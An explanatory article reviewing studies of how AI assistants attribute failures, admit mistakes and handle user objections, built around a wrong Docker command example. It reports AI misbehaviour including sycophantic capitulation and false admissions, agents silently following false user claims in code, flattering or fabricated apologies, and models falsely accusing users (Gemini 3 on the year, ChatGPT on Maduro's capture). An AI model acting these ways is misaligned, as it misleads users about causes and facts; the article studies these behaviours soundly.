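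Even a full record may not be enough to determine the cause of a failure. Tang and colleagues had whole sessions, including traces of the commands that agents ran, but they couldn't determine the cause in 27 per cent of the episodes, and in about half of those involving faulty code. The missing information was often the state of the project or of the running program, so an assistant should ask for the complete output and the result of a fresh test before it decides what caused the failure.

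An assistant may also give too little weight to what the user reports. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products, and varied the source named for each. Overall, the models favoured governments most, then newspapers, and individual people and social media users least. But repeating a claim from a less trusted source could reverse the preference.

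The people in that experiment were invented names above a table, so models may give more weight to an actual user in the conversation. But if the pattern holds, a model would trust an old documentation page over a user who says the command has a space, and ten tutorials copied from one another would make this worse. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) found that models followed the most recent information more consistently than explicit statements about which source was reliable. A new error message might therefore lead an assistant to overlook that the containers had started that morning.

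Users' guesses cause the opposite problem, because models often adopt them without saying so. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven leading models questions with and without a user's suggested answer, and told them to name any information they had relied on. When the suggestion had changed the answer, nine of the models acknowledged it in only 1 to 31 per cent of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71 per cent, but it also said it had relied on the suggestion in 65 per cent of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference. If a user suspects the installation and the assistant agrees, the user may therefore mistake a repetition of their own guess for an independent opinion.

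Marozzo and Liò's system separates a user's observations from their guesses. It treats "The pump hums but does not start" as an observation and "I think the valve is faulty" as a cause to test. When the researchers added a plausible but wrong guess to ten cases, the average score fell only from 80 to 76, though the system still chose the wrong guess in two of them.

By the same standard, a user who says "I always type it with a space and it works" is reporting an observation. They would be unlikely to say this if only the hyphenated spelling worked on their machine, so it should raise the probability that the assistant's command is wrong. "My Docker must be broken" is a guess that the assistant may have prompted.

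### Judging its own earlier answer

The assistant may put its own command on the list and still not judge it fairly. Language models correct their own errors less readily than identical errors from someone else. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same mistakes, some as simple as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer.

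A model's "blind spot" is the proportion of correct answers it loses when a mistake is in its own text instead of the user's message. For example, a model that gets 80 of 100 questions right when the mistake is in the user's message, but 28 when it is in the model's own text, has a blind spot of 65 per cent. The average was 64.5 per cent across 14 open models that did not use step-by-step reasoning. Lack of knowledge can't explain the gap, because the models could correct the same mistakes in the user's message.

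Tsui attributes the gap to training. In several widely used training sets, the typical example answer contains no word, such as "wait" or "however", that might introduce a correction. Adding "Wait" after the model's mistake reduced the blind spot by 89 per cent. Training one model on 5,306 examples, many with corrections, reduced it by 76 per cent. Reasoning models, whose training data has many more corrections, had little or no blind spot.

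The 64.5 per cent figure doesn't show how often assistants miss their own mistakes in practice, because Tsui planted the errors. In another test, Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4 to 11 per cent. They may not have known enough to catch the rest.

For finished code, reasoning did not remove the bias. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models fix real software problems and then rate how likely the fixes were to be correct. Automated tests showed which fixes worked. The table gives the chance that a model rated a working fix above a failing one. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

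| Where the model rated its own fix | Working fix rated higher |
|---|---|
| In a new conversation, as text from the user | 99% |
| Later in the same conversation | 92% |
| In the same reply | 89% |

The models mainly overrated code that didn't work, and letting them reason more didn't consistently help. Stating who had written the code made little difference by itself, but the bias appeared when the code was in the model's own part of the conversation. Reasoning models may have learned to catch mistakes while working on a problem but not to reassess an answer they have already given.

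A product team could use this by copying the failed command and the error message into a new conversation and asking what is wrong. The assistant would then see its old command much as it would see someone else's. Neither study tested troubleshooting, but the change is easy to make.

A model's earlier mistakes also affect its later answers. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models problems over several messages, adding information or correcting false details. When the models gave wrong final answers to problems they could usually solve with all the information at once, between 70 and 90 per cent of the errors came from their earlier replies. The researchers used another model, GPT-4o, to trace the errors, so the figure depends on its judgement.

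Medical conversations show a similar pattern. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5 was wrong in 39 per cent of replies that followed a wrong one, compared with 6 per cent of those that followed a correct one. Some of that gap probably arose because some conversations were harder throughout.

Asking the assistant to think again may not be enough. When users questioned wrong answers in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), the Claude model kept 57 to 59 per cent of its wrong answers to answerable questions and corrected 12 to 24 per cent. Rejected ideas can also return. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) examined 748 wrong answers that ten models gave only after a conversation had included a rejected proposal. The rejected material appeared in 446 of them. The hyphen could likewise reappear in a later command after the user has rejected it.

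Feedback from tools seems to help agents correct their own mistakes. Among the resolved coding episodes that Tang and colleagues studied, agents had corrected themselves in only 3 per cent. The figure was 20 per cent for malformed commands, where the terminal often exposes the mistake at once. Both figures exclude mistakes that agents fixed before any developer objected.

### Finding the faulty step automatically

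Researchers are also trying to automate failure attribution, mainly for teams of AI agents. A model reads the log of a failed run and identifies the agent and the step that caused the failure. The standard test is Who&When, a dataset published in 2025. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) describes it as 184 failed runs, each labeled with the first decisive error.

Early results were poor. The simplest method gives a model the whole log and asks once. In a comparison in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), it found the faulty step in 16 per cent of the short, automatically generated runs and 5 per cent of the longer, hand-crafted ones. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in October 2026. The short logs averaged 9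 steps and the long ones 29.

| Model | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The best models found the faulty step in about half of the short logs and two fifths of the long ones. Judging by the percentages, the test seems to have used only 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so a small difference between two models may reflect a single log. Zheng and colleagues did not test GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5, which may do better. The models they tested were much better at naming the right agent than at finding its mistake. An assistant may similarly be right that its own advice caused a failure but wrong about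 which instruction was at fault.

Models may contain more information about the faulty step than their answers show. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of seven small open models. For the largest, a Qwen model, the classifier found the faulty step in 48 per cent of the short logs, while prompting found it in at most 14 per cent. The researchers then strengthened the connection between the parts of the model that attended to the faulty step and those that wrote the answer, which raised the model's own score to 30 per cent. But the classifiers learned from labelled examples, so they may have picked up regularities in the dataset as well as real signs of error.

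Such regularities are common in these datasets. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that on every benchmark it examined, a strong strategy was to always choose the first step or always choose the last, depending on the benchmark. A judge that has learned where errors usually occur can therefore score well without analyzing any particular failure.

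Newer datasets are much larger. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, which has 12,326 failed runs. Its creators inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, so they knew which step had caused the failure. But the inserted errors can be easy to recognise. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a classifier that read one step's reasoning at a time found the error in 95 to 100 per cent of the runs from two agent systems. GPT-4.1 found it in only 59 per cent of the runs from one of those systems, although it had more information. *DeFA* (2026) points out that some runs also have more than one acceptable answer.

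A lenient score can hide false accusations. The Aegis benchmark contains 9,533 failed runs with 24,843 inserted errors, according to *Who Broke the System?* (2026). *Auditing Failure Attribution* found that accusing every agent in every run tied with GPT-4.1 on one standard score. On a stricter score that required naming the exact set of faulty agents, accusing everyone did 19 points worse. An assistant that apologised for everything could look good on a lenient test for the same reason.

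These benchmarks mostly assume that one of the agents was at fault. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* also built its own test from 100 failed runs and removed 12 in which the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. A chat assistant can't remove such cases, and in troubleshooting the user or the environment may well be the source of the failure.

The assistant has an advantage over a model that can only read a log because it can run the failed step again. Who&When Pro identified the cause of a failure by changing one step and seeing the outcome change. With the Docker command, the assistant can ask the user to change only the spelling. If the containers start, the installation was working and the command was wrong for that machine. A coding agent that suspects a test was already failing can run it on the code as it was before its edits.

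## Admitting an error and confirming what the user had right

Once the tests point to the assistant's command, it has to tell the user. By then the user may have typed the hyphen several times, apologised for breaking their setup and started to reinstall Docker. If the assistant supplies the right command without mentioning its mistake, the containers will start, but the user might go on believing that their memory or their installation was at fault.

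Researchers have mostly studied such admissions as a way to repair trust, first with robots and voice assistants and more recently with chatbots.

### Robots and speakers that take the blame

In *Critic, compatriot, or chump?* (Groom, Chen and colleagues, 2010), people taught a robot their personal preferences. The robot then performed poorly and blamed the person, the team or itself. People reacted strongly against the robot that blamed them and preferred the robot that blamed itself to the other two. Buchholz, Kulms and Kopp add, in *It’s (Not) Your Fault! Blame and Trust Repair in Human-Agent Cooperation*, that people also considered the robot that blamed them less competent, but that their trust did not differ significantly depending on whom the robot blamed.

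A later experiment also varied the tone of the apology. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, Mahmood, Fung and colleagues (2022) had 37 people order items from shopping lists through five simulated voice assistants. Each assistant misunderstood one word with two meanings, such as "bow", which can be a hair bow or an archery bow. When the participant reported the error, the assistant said "Let's try that again" and found the right item. Four of the five also apologised, either seriously or jokingly, and either took the blame or shifted it to their engineers.

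The serious assistant that took the blame said, "I confused the items because there are multiple items for this keyword." The serious one that shifted the blame said the engineering team must have made an error in the previous night's update. The joking versions added remarks about English being unnatural for machines, or about engineers working behind the assistant's back. Participants rated each assistant from 1 to 5.

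| What the assistant did | "Acknowledged the mistake as its own" | Likeability |
|---|---|---|
| Apologised seriously and took the blame | 4.57 | 4.26 |
| Apologised jokingly and took the blame | 3.81 | 3.68 |
| Did not apologise | 2.54 | 3.81 |
| Apologised seriously and blamed the engineers | 2.16 | 3.60 |
| Apologised jokingly and blamed the engineers | 1.92 | 3.49 |

People liked the serious, blame-taking assistant best and thought it more intelligent than the three others that apologised. Compared with no apology, though, its only statistically significant advantage was likeability. A bad apology could be worse than none, since people were more willing to make future use of the assistant that didn't apologise (3.81) than the one that apologised seriously but blamed its engineers (3.24).

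The sample was small and mostly young women, and nobody was really buying anything. A bigger limitation for the Docker story is that the participants had the shopping list in front of them. They had no reason to doubt that they had asked for the right thing, and none of the assistants gave them one.

### When an outside cause goes down better

Taking the blame doesn't always work best. In *AI Apology*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) reviewed studies of apologies by AI systems, mainly from 2020 to 2023, and described the results as inconsistent. In some earlier work, an apology made people like a machine again but did less to restore their view of its intelligence.

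The best-known exception is *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust*, a 2021 experiment by Taenyun Kim and Hayeon Song. 193 people invested on the advice of an AI agent that let them down and then apologised. One version of the agent had a human icon and called itself "I", while the other had a picture of a computer and called itself an algorithm. The agent either took full responsibility or attributed part of it to an outside cause, such as an abnormality in its environment. According to Mahmood and colleagues' summary, the human-like agent did better when it took full responsibility, and the machine-like agent did better when it pointed to an outside cause.

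One possible reason is that people think of a machine's abilities as fixed. If so, they may take its admission that it lacks some ability as a sign of a permanent defect, whereas they expect a human-like agent to improve. A chat assistant is hard to classify as machine-like or human-like, since it says "I" and writes fluently but has no face and readily calls itself an AI.

Studies of robots have found similar exceptions. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation task by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions and then explained why. Trust recovered best when the robot attributed the failure to outside factors and worst when it cited a lack of integrity.

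These results are a poor guide to what an assistant should say, because the cause of a failure is a matter of fact. The assistant can mention that Docker changed the spelling, because that happened, but it can't invent a server problem because people react well to outside causes. Even a true outside cause can sound like an excuse if it comes first. "I gave you the old spelling, which Docker has since replaced" explains the error more fully than "Docker changed the command", which leaves out why the assistant gave the old one.

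According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a paper on repairing robot failures, common verbal repairs such as apologies stop restoring people's belief in a robot's ability and integrity as its failures accumulate. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites an experiment in which a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than one that had not responded to its failure at all. A chat assistant can't easily promise that an error won't happen again, because the same model may give the same stale command in the next conversation.

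### Apologising, explaining or just fixing it

Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, compared three kinds of apology that chatbots commonly produce. They showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake and a fictional user noticed. The chatbot gave the wrong time for a booking, invented a research paper, or suggested nursing and teaching to a woman who had said she liked problem-solving and teamwork. Participants then chose between pairs of apologies, all followed by the same correction.

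| Kind of apology | Wording for the wrong booking time |
|---|---|
| Rote | "I'm sorry." |
| Explanatory | An apology, and a statement that the chatbot had not accounted for the time zone |
| Empathic | A stronger apology, and a statement that the mix-up might have caused confusion and inconvenience |

People preferred the explanatory apology overall, and clearly preferred it for the booking. For the gender-biased career advice, they preferred the empathic apology, partly because some saw the explanation, which mentioned biased training data, as an excuse. For the invented paper, none of the differences was statistically significant.

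The explanation for the booking error was more specific than the one for the invented paper, which may have mattered. "I didn't account for the time zone" tells Alice what went wrong and what to check next time. For the invented paper, the chatbot explained that it generates responses from patterns in its training data without checking them, which is true of almost any mistake it could make. Ashktorab and colleagues did not compare specific and general explanations, but *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* cites earlier work with robots in which detailed explanations restored trust better than generic acknowledgements. In the Docker story, "I gave you the version 1 spelling" is more specific than "as an AI, I sometimes get commands wrong."

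The most common complaint about both explanatory and empathic apologies was unnecessary information. People gave this reason 19 per cent of the time when they rejected an explanatory apology and 14 per cent of the time when they rejected an empathic one. People who chose the rote apology did so mainly because it was short. An assistant should therefore include an explanation only if it is useful enough to warrant the extra length.

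About 12 per cent of the comments on the wrong booking time blamed the user, for example for unclear input, although the researchers had presented the error as the chatbot's. An assistant therefore can't assume that a user will work out that they did nothing wrong.

People's preferences may not predict what they do. In an online experiment described by TU Dortmund University, 261 people used a conversational AI that suffered a simulated failure. Some then received human-like responses such as apologies and follow-up questions. Others received explanations of the system's output or were shown what would have changed it. Both approaches restored people's stated trust about equally, but those who got explanations were significantly more likely to keep using the system.

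A machine can also correct its mistake without discussing it. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* cites a study in which robots that fixed their own errors without asking permission regained more trust than robots that waited for approval or did nothing. In *My Bad! Repairing Intelligent Voice Assistant Errors Improves Interaction*, Cuadra, Li and colleagues had 101 people give tasks to Amazon's Alexa and found that interactions improved when it repaired its own misunderstandings. When Alexa plays heavy metal after a request for relaxing music, the listener can tell that the mistake was Alexa's, but a Docker user can't tell whose mistake made a command fail. If an assistant with terminal access silently replaces the hyphen with a space, the containers start, but the user may think that their installation is broken and the assistant has found a way around it.

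### Is trust the right goal?

These experiments mostly measure how people feel about the machine and whether they would use it again. They seldom measure whether people correctly identify who erred, or whether they regain confidence in something they knew. An apology can improve the usual measures without changing either of these outcomes.

van der Hoorn, Neerincx and de Graaf (2021), in *I think you are doing a bad job!*, tested directly whether it matters that the blame is correct. Sixty people played a picture game with Pepper, a humanoid robot. After the first round, a screen showed that the team had come sixth and that either the person or the robot had done worse. The robot then said "I think I am doing a bad job" or "I think you are doing a bad job". For half of the participants this matched the scores, and for the other half it contradicted them.

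People found the robot friendlier and a more trustworthy partner when it blamed itself, and they were more willing to work with it again. Whom the robot blamed accounted for about 26 per cent of the variation in friendliness ratings, compared with less than 1 per cent for whether the blame was correct. Correctness had no significant overall effect on any of the measures. People rated the robot friendliest when it wrongly blamed itself, but that pattern fell just short of statistical significance.

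With 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Van der Hoorn and colleagues also suggest that wrongly assigned blame may be amusing in a game with little at stake. Still, the participants could see from the scores that the robot was wrong, and they did not clearly rate it lower for that. A company that trained an assistant on ratings like these would have little reason to prefer true admissions to false ones.

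The experiment by Buchholz and colleagues raises the same problem. Thirty-six people played a Tetris-like puzzle game with a virtual agent called Sam. Sam moved first and always took the same U-shaped block, which made rows hard to complete and left the person no choice of block. The researchers also made sure that every team would miss its target. Sam then blamed either itself or the player.

When Sam blamed itself, it said it had caught a virus and couldn't concentrate, and promised this wouldn't happen again. Both the excuse and the promise were made up, yet people rated this version 3.8 out of 5 for trustworthiness, compared with 2.6 for the version that blamed them. They were also much keener to play with it again (4.0 against 2.3). Players Sam blamed felt more shame (2.6 against 1.7), even though Sam had controlled the choice of blocks.

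Buchholz and colleagues asked players who was responsible for the result, which few of the other studies did. About half said they and Sam were equally responsible, and Sam's accusation or admission made no significant difference to the answers. Of the 17 or so who named only one party, about 12 named the one Sam had blamed, so Sam's words may have had an influence that a larger study would detect. The experiment shows that what an agent says about blame can clearly change how people feel, but any effect on what they believe about the cause is unclear.

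There is a strong case that an assistant's main aim should be to leave the user with accurate beliefs, because the user will act on them later. The Docker user will see "command not found" again, perhaps without an assistant to help. If they have learned that their own spelling was right, they will try that first instead of assuming their installation is fragile and reinstalling it again.

Restoring trust to its earlier level can also be a mistake. Harland and colleagues note that people can trust a machine too little or too much, and that too much trust can lead them to rely on it when they shouldn't. After the Docker failure, the user has good reason to trust the assistant less about the spelling of commands, and roughly as much as before about what a container is. If a warm apology restored their general confidence, they would be just as likely to trust the next outdated command.

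Joint work depends on goodwill, and people may ignore an accurate statement if it annoys them. In *When the robot criticizes you*, a robot taught people physical movements and then evaluated how well they had copied them. People who received a bad evaluation tended to dismiss it and blame the robot. Mahmood and colleagues also describe a 2004 driving-simulator experiment with a talking in-car system. Drivers felt more at ease and paid better attention to the road when the system blamed problems on outside conditions than when it blamed the driver.

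This is a good argument for careful wording, but not for changing the facts. A user who feels insulted may close the window before reading the correct command. When the assistant is at fault, accuracy and tact seldom conflict, because accepting the blame is accurate and most people welcome it. They do conflict when the assistant did not make the error, because an apology would then be [pleasant but false](#).

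### What a useful admission contains

Harland and colleagues list twelve components of an apology, drawn from research on human apologies. The components include saying "sorry", accepting responsibility, explaining what happened, expressing regret, promising to change, offering repair and asking for forgiveness. The review illustrates them with a café server who looks at a phone and spills coffee over a customer's book.

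The customer in that example never wonders whether they spilled the coffee themselves, which may be why none of the twelve components is telling the injured person they were right. After a technical failure, the user often needs to hear that. The parts below follow from what the Docker user has to know to get the containers running and correct their false beliefs. No experiment has tested these parts together.

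The admission should name the wrong statement. "Sorry for the confusion" doesn't identify a mistake or who was confused. The assistant in the story has to withdraw both of its false statements, the one about the command and the one about the installation. If it corrects only the command's spelling, the user may type the new command and then still reinstall.

The assistant should also say what the user had right, in enough detail that they can rely on it later. "You were right" is too vague if the user has made several claims and some were wrong, so the assistant should name the correct one, as in "The command does have a space, as you said." If the user never mentioned how they normally type the command, the assistant can't know what they believed and should not praise them for knowledge they haven't shown. It can instead write, "If you usually type it with a space, that's correct."

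The user then needs to know which steps to skip or undo. Wrong advice often leads to further changes, such as an extra folder in the path or a script edited to contain the hyphen. The assistant can reread the conversation and list the changes it recommended because of the mistake. If the user is doing something risky or slow, the message should start with "stop" rather than an apology.

The assistant should then give the correction and the evidence for it. Because the assistant has just been wrong, an observation from the user's own machine is a better reason to believe the correction than another confident statement. The best evidence is often a successful run of the user's own command.

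The apology can be one short sentence. A serious tone did better than a joke in the voice-assistant experiment. A long expression of sympathy risks burying the instruction the user needs. It's best to leave out any promise the assistant can't keep.

Suppose that the user said at the start that they type `docker compose` with a space. On the assistant's advice they have added a folder to the path, and they are about to reinstall Docker. They have just run `docker compose version`, which printed a version number. A poor reply might be:

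> Sorry for the confusion! Let's try `docker compose up` instead.

The command is right and the message is short, but the user doesn't learn that the hyphen was the assistant's mistake, that the installation is probably fine, or that they can remove the folder. The word "instead" also makes the correct command sound like a workaround.

Another poor reply goes too far the other way:

> I'm so sorry. I understand how frustrating this must be, and I take full responsibility for everything that has gone wrong today. I'm an AI and I sometimes make mistakes, but I promise this won't happen again. Please run `docker compose up`.

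This reply accepts blame without naming an error. "Everything" may include problems that the assistant didn't cause, the explanation would fit any mistake, and the promise is empty. The reply might score well for warmth, but the user learns no more about their installation from it than from the shorter one.

A useful admission could read:

> You don't need to reinstall Docker. I gave you `docker-compose` with a hyphen, which is an old spelling, and then wrongly blamed your installation. You were right that the command has a space. Your version check worked with the space, so Compose is installed. You can now run `docker compose up`. If the containers start, you can also take the folder I asked you to add out of your path. I'm sorry for the wasted time.

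This reply is longer than either of the poor ones, but almost every sentence gives the user something to do or to believe. The offer to remove the folder depends on the result because the version check doesn't prove that everything works.

At this point the assistant's fault is likely but not certain. If the assistant has weaker evidence than a successful version check, it can write "I now think my command was the problem" and ask for one more test. Once the containers start, the assistant can settle the question with a short follow-up such as "That confirms your spelling was right" while the user is looking at the result.

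An admission is harder to support if the user has already reinstalled Docker, because a successful version check now shows only that the new installation works. The assistant can ask whether the containers had started earlier that day, or have the user try both spellings of the command. If the command still fails with a hyphen but works with a space, the reinstallation did not fix the original error, and the old installation was probably fine. The assistant should then say that the reinstallation was unnecessary and help the user check which settings it removed.

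## Disagreeing with the user without false apology or accusation

An assistant should admit a mistake only if it made one. Suppose it gives the current command, `docker compose up`, but the user types `docker-compose up` out of habit, sees "command not found" and writes, "Your command doesn't work." If the assistant apologises, it falsely admits fault, and the user keeps the habit that caused the failure. The opposite mistake is to accuse the user falsely. For example, an assistant that gave the outdated command might insist that it is correct and tell the user to check their typing.

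### Why assistants give way

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. The usual explanation is that developers train models on human approval. People choose which of two answers they prefer, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to a correct one that doesn't, the assistant earns a higher score for agreeing.

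Sharma and colleagues (2023) provided the main evidence for this explanation in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. According to the summary in *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), they found that assistants often agreed with a user's stated view, endorsed weak arguments and changed correct answers when the user objected, and that human preference data could reward this behaviour.

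Newer evidence suggests that sycophancy starts before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured it after each training stage of three small open models. Once the models had learned from large amounts of text and then from example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent as high as they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

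Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of example answers may matter more than users' preferences. However, some of those examples may come from older assistants that had learned to please people. The three models are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones, whose training stages outsiders can't test separately.

### How often current assistants give way

In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged the answers of 14 models with scripted objections such as "That's completely false." About 96 per cent of the models' first answers to factual questions were correct, so nearly all the objections to those answers were wrong. Across facts, explanations and advice, the models kept their original claim in 65 per cent of replies, softened it in 18 per cent and abandoned it in 15 per cent. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in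 0.8 per cent of replies, while an older, much smaller DeepSeek model did so in 40 per cent.

An apology was a poor sign that a model had changed its answer. A third of the replies contained one, and 59 per cent of those kept the original claim. The models apologised in 42 per cent of replies to harsher objections and 23 per cent of replies to mild ones. In the Docker case, "I'm sorry about that! Run `docker compose up`" repeats the correct command but suggests that the earlier message contained a mistake, so the user may look for a difference between two identical commands.

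Newer models give in to social pressure less often. Parikh's *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 38 models under such pressure, for example from a user who insisted that 5 × 9 = 54 and became contemptuous. The oldest third gave in 43 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for models released since mid-2025. But a model that rejects false arithmetic can still favour the user's side when giving advice. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that all 102 models it tested gave more reasons for the user's initial leaning than against it, with no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

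Whether a model resists a user's suggestion also depends on how sure the user sounds. Parikh asked 45 models to choose between two defensible options, such as names for a cat. Adding "right?" to a suggestion made older models more likely to agree and newer ones less likely. Adding "maybe?" made every model more likely to agree than a neutral question did, by 20 points on average. If the same happens in troubleshooting, a model is especially likely to agree with a user who hesitantly asks whether their Docker installation might be broken.

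### When the user contradicts the documentation

A coding agent that gives in to a mistaken user can change files as well as what it says. In a September 2026 test, Parikh gave agents small software projects and had a user insist on a claim that the project's documentation contradicted. Parikh counted how many of each agent's six replies went along with the false claim without mentioning the contradiction.

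Claude Code, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never did. OpenAI's Codex did so all six times. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did so six times when it ran in OpenCode, a program that lets different models work as coding agents, but only three times in Google's own Gemini CLI. The software around a model can therefore affect whether the user hears about a disagreement. With six replies per system, small differences mean little, but the gap between zero and six is hard to attribute to chance.

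It can be reasonable for an assistant to follow an instruction that conflicts with the documentation, because the documentation may be out of date or the project's owner may want to depart from it. But the assistant is at fault if it doesn't mention the conflict, because the user can't make that decision without knowing about it.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies a more destructive case, in which an agent finishes a job correctly and a later message falsely accuses it of an error. An agent that believes the accusation may damage sound work. *Your Wish Is My Commit* points out that most coding benchmarks reward agents for resolving problems and give no credit for leaving good code alone.

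A false admission can also affect later answers. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) pressed small open models to accept false corrections on factual questions they had twice answered correctly. One Llama model gave in on 300 of 313 questions. In a follow-up with 46 such cases, it answered 16 correctly when the whole argument stayed in the conversation and 42 when the researchers replaced it with a neutral exchange. Other models mostly recovered without that change.

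### When an objection should change the answer

An assistant that never gave way would also never correct itself. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small open models multiple-choice questions and answered every reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The objection contained no information, but it led the models to correct some wrong answers as well as abandon some right ones. The effect on accuracy is:

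> change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

Here a is the share of first answers that were right, c is the share of wrong answers the model corrected, and k is the share of right answers it abandoned. The model Qwen3-4B got 66 per cent of its first answers right, then corrected 43.2 per cent of the wrong ones and abandoned 13.6 per cent of the right ones. Its accuracy therefore rose by 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, or 5.7 percentage points. When Lee limited its replies to 96 tokens, or a few sentences, the model had too little room to work through the question again. It corrected only 12.3 per cent of its wrong answers, and the gain disappeared.

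The gains and losses from bare objections balance when a = c ÷ (c + k), where a is the share of answers that were right at first, c is the share of errors corrected and k is the share of right answers abandoned. For Qwen3-4B, the balance point is 76 per cent. As assistants get better, insistence alone becomes a worse reason to change an answer, because they have more right answers to lose. An assistant that was right 96 per cent of the time and still corrected 43.2 per cent of its errors would benefit from bare objections only if it abandoned fewer than 1.8 per cent of its right answers.

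Real users don't object at random. Someone who uses Docker every day is more likely to object to a wrong command than to a right one, so their first objection is a good reason to check again.

It is hard to make a model resist false objections without also making it stubborn. Lee altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity so that it stopped abandoning right answers, but the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns of the same problem. Telling Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect.

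### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

On November 17, 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model the date. As BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* recounts, the model's training data ended in 2024, and it insisted that the year was still 2024. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results, the model falsely accused him of trying to trick it with AI-generated fakes and listed supposed "dead giveaways" in the images.

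The model had reason to be careful with Karpathy's evidence. People can forge articles and screenshots, and the model couldn't look anything up because Karpathy had forgotten to turn on Google Search. But its own evidence that the year was 2024 was very weak. A conversation can't take place before the training data ends, and people use a model for months or years after that. Even without Karpathy's evidence, the model should have expected the date to be later than anything in its data.

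Nor did the unfamiliar headlines show that Karpathy was lying. They would be unfamiliar whether he had forged them or a year had simply passed, so their strangeness couldn't distinguish between the two. The simpler explanation was that time had passed, since it required no forger with a motive and a stack of consistent fakes. Karpathy could also see a clock, and the model couldn't. A sensible reply would have been:

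> My training data ends in 2024, so it's probably later now. I can't see a clock or search the web, so I'll go by your date. If you turn on search, I can check the headlines.

The dispute ended when Karpathy turned on search. The model found the same news itself, wrote that its "internal clock was wrong" and apologised for "gaslighting" him. He had already shown it search results, so the main difference was that it could now run the search itself, which it could have asked to do at the start.

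Search doesn't always remove the suspicion. In February 2026, the blog post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* quoted Gemini 3 Pro's visible reasoning about real search results. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model answered reasonably, but its reasoning described the results as suggesting "alternate reality or satire". In another case, it reasoned that someone was testing how it handled invented future events. It nearly always reached a reasonable answer, so a user who read only the answers would not have noticed the suspicion.

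### Other true events that models rejected

On January 3, 2026, the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. According to *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, Claude first replied that this hadn't happened as of its training cutoff, then searched and corrected itself. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, by Gary Marcus, quotes more of the answer, which attributed the supposed confusion to "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation".

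Perplexity, an AI search engine, also suggested that the user had probably seen misinformation. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) argues that old training data can't fully explain these answers, because ChatGPT searched and answered the same question correctly two days later. The systems could search the web but didn't always do so. Claude and ChatGPT had similar gaps in their knowledge, but Claude responded by searching, while ChatGPT responded by telling the user they were wrong.

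*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) found the same mistake on a larger scale when it tested whether models could identify invented references in academic papers. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41 per cent of real papers published mostly between 2021 and 2023, and 76 per cent of those from 2024 and 2025. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose training data was more recent, wrongly flagged 7 and 12 per cent of the newer papers. Reminding models of their training cutoff reduced false accusations, mostly because they declined to judge more often. Declining is less useful than a correct answer but much better than accusing an honest author.

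Telling a model the date may only partly solve the problem. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured both the year a model states and the year its verbs imply. For example, a model that continues "In 2025 there" with "will" is treating 2025 as the future. Putting a different year in the prompt changed the stated year 95 per cent of the time but the implied year less than 2 per cent. A model can therefore repeat the right date and still write as if the year were earlier.

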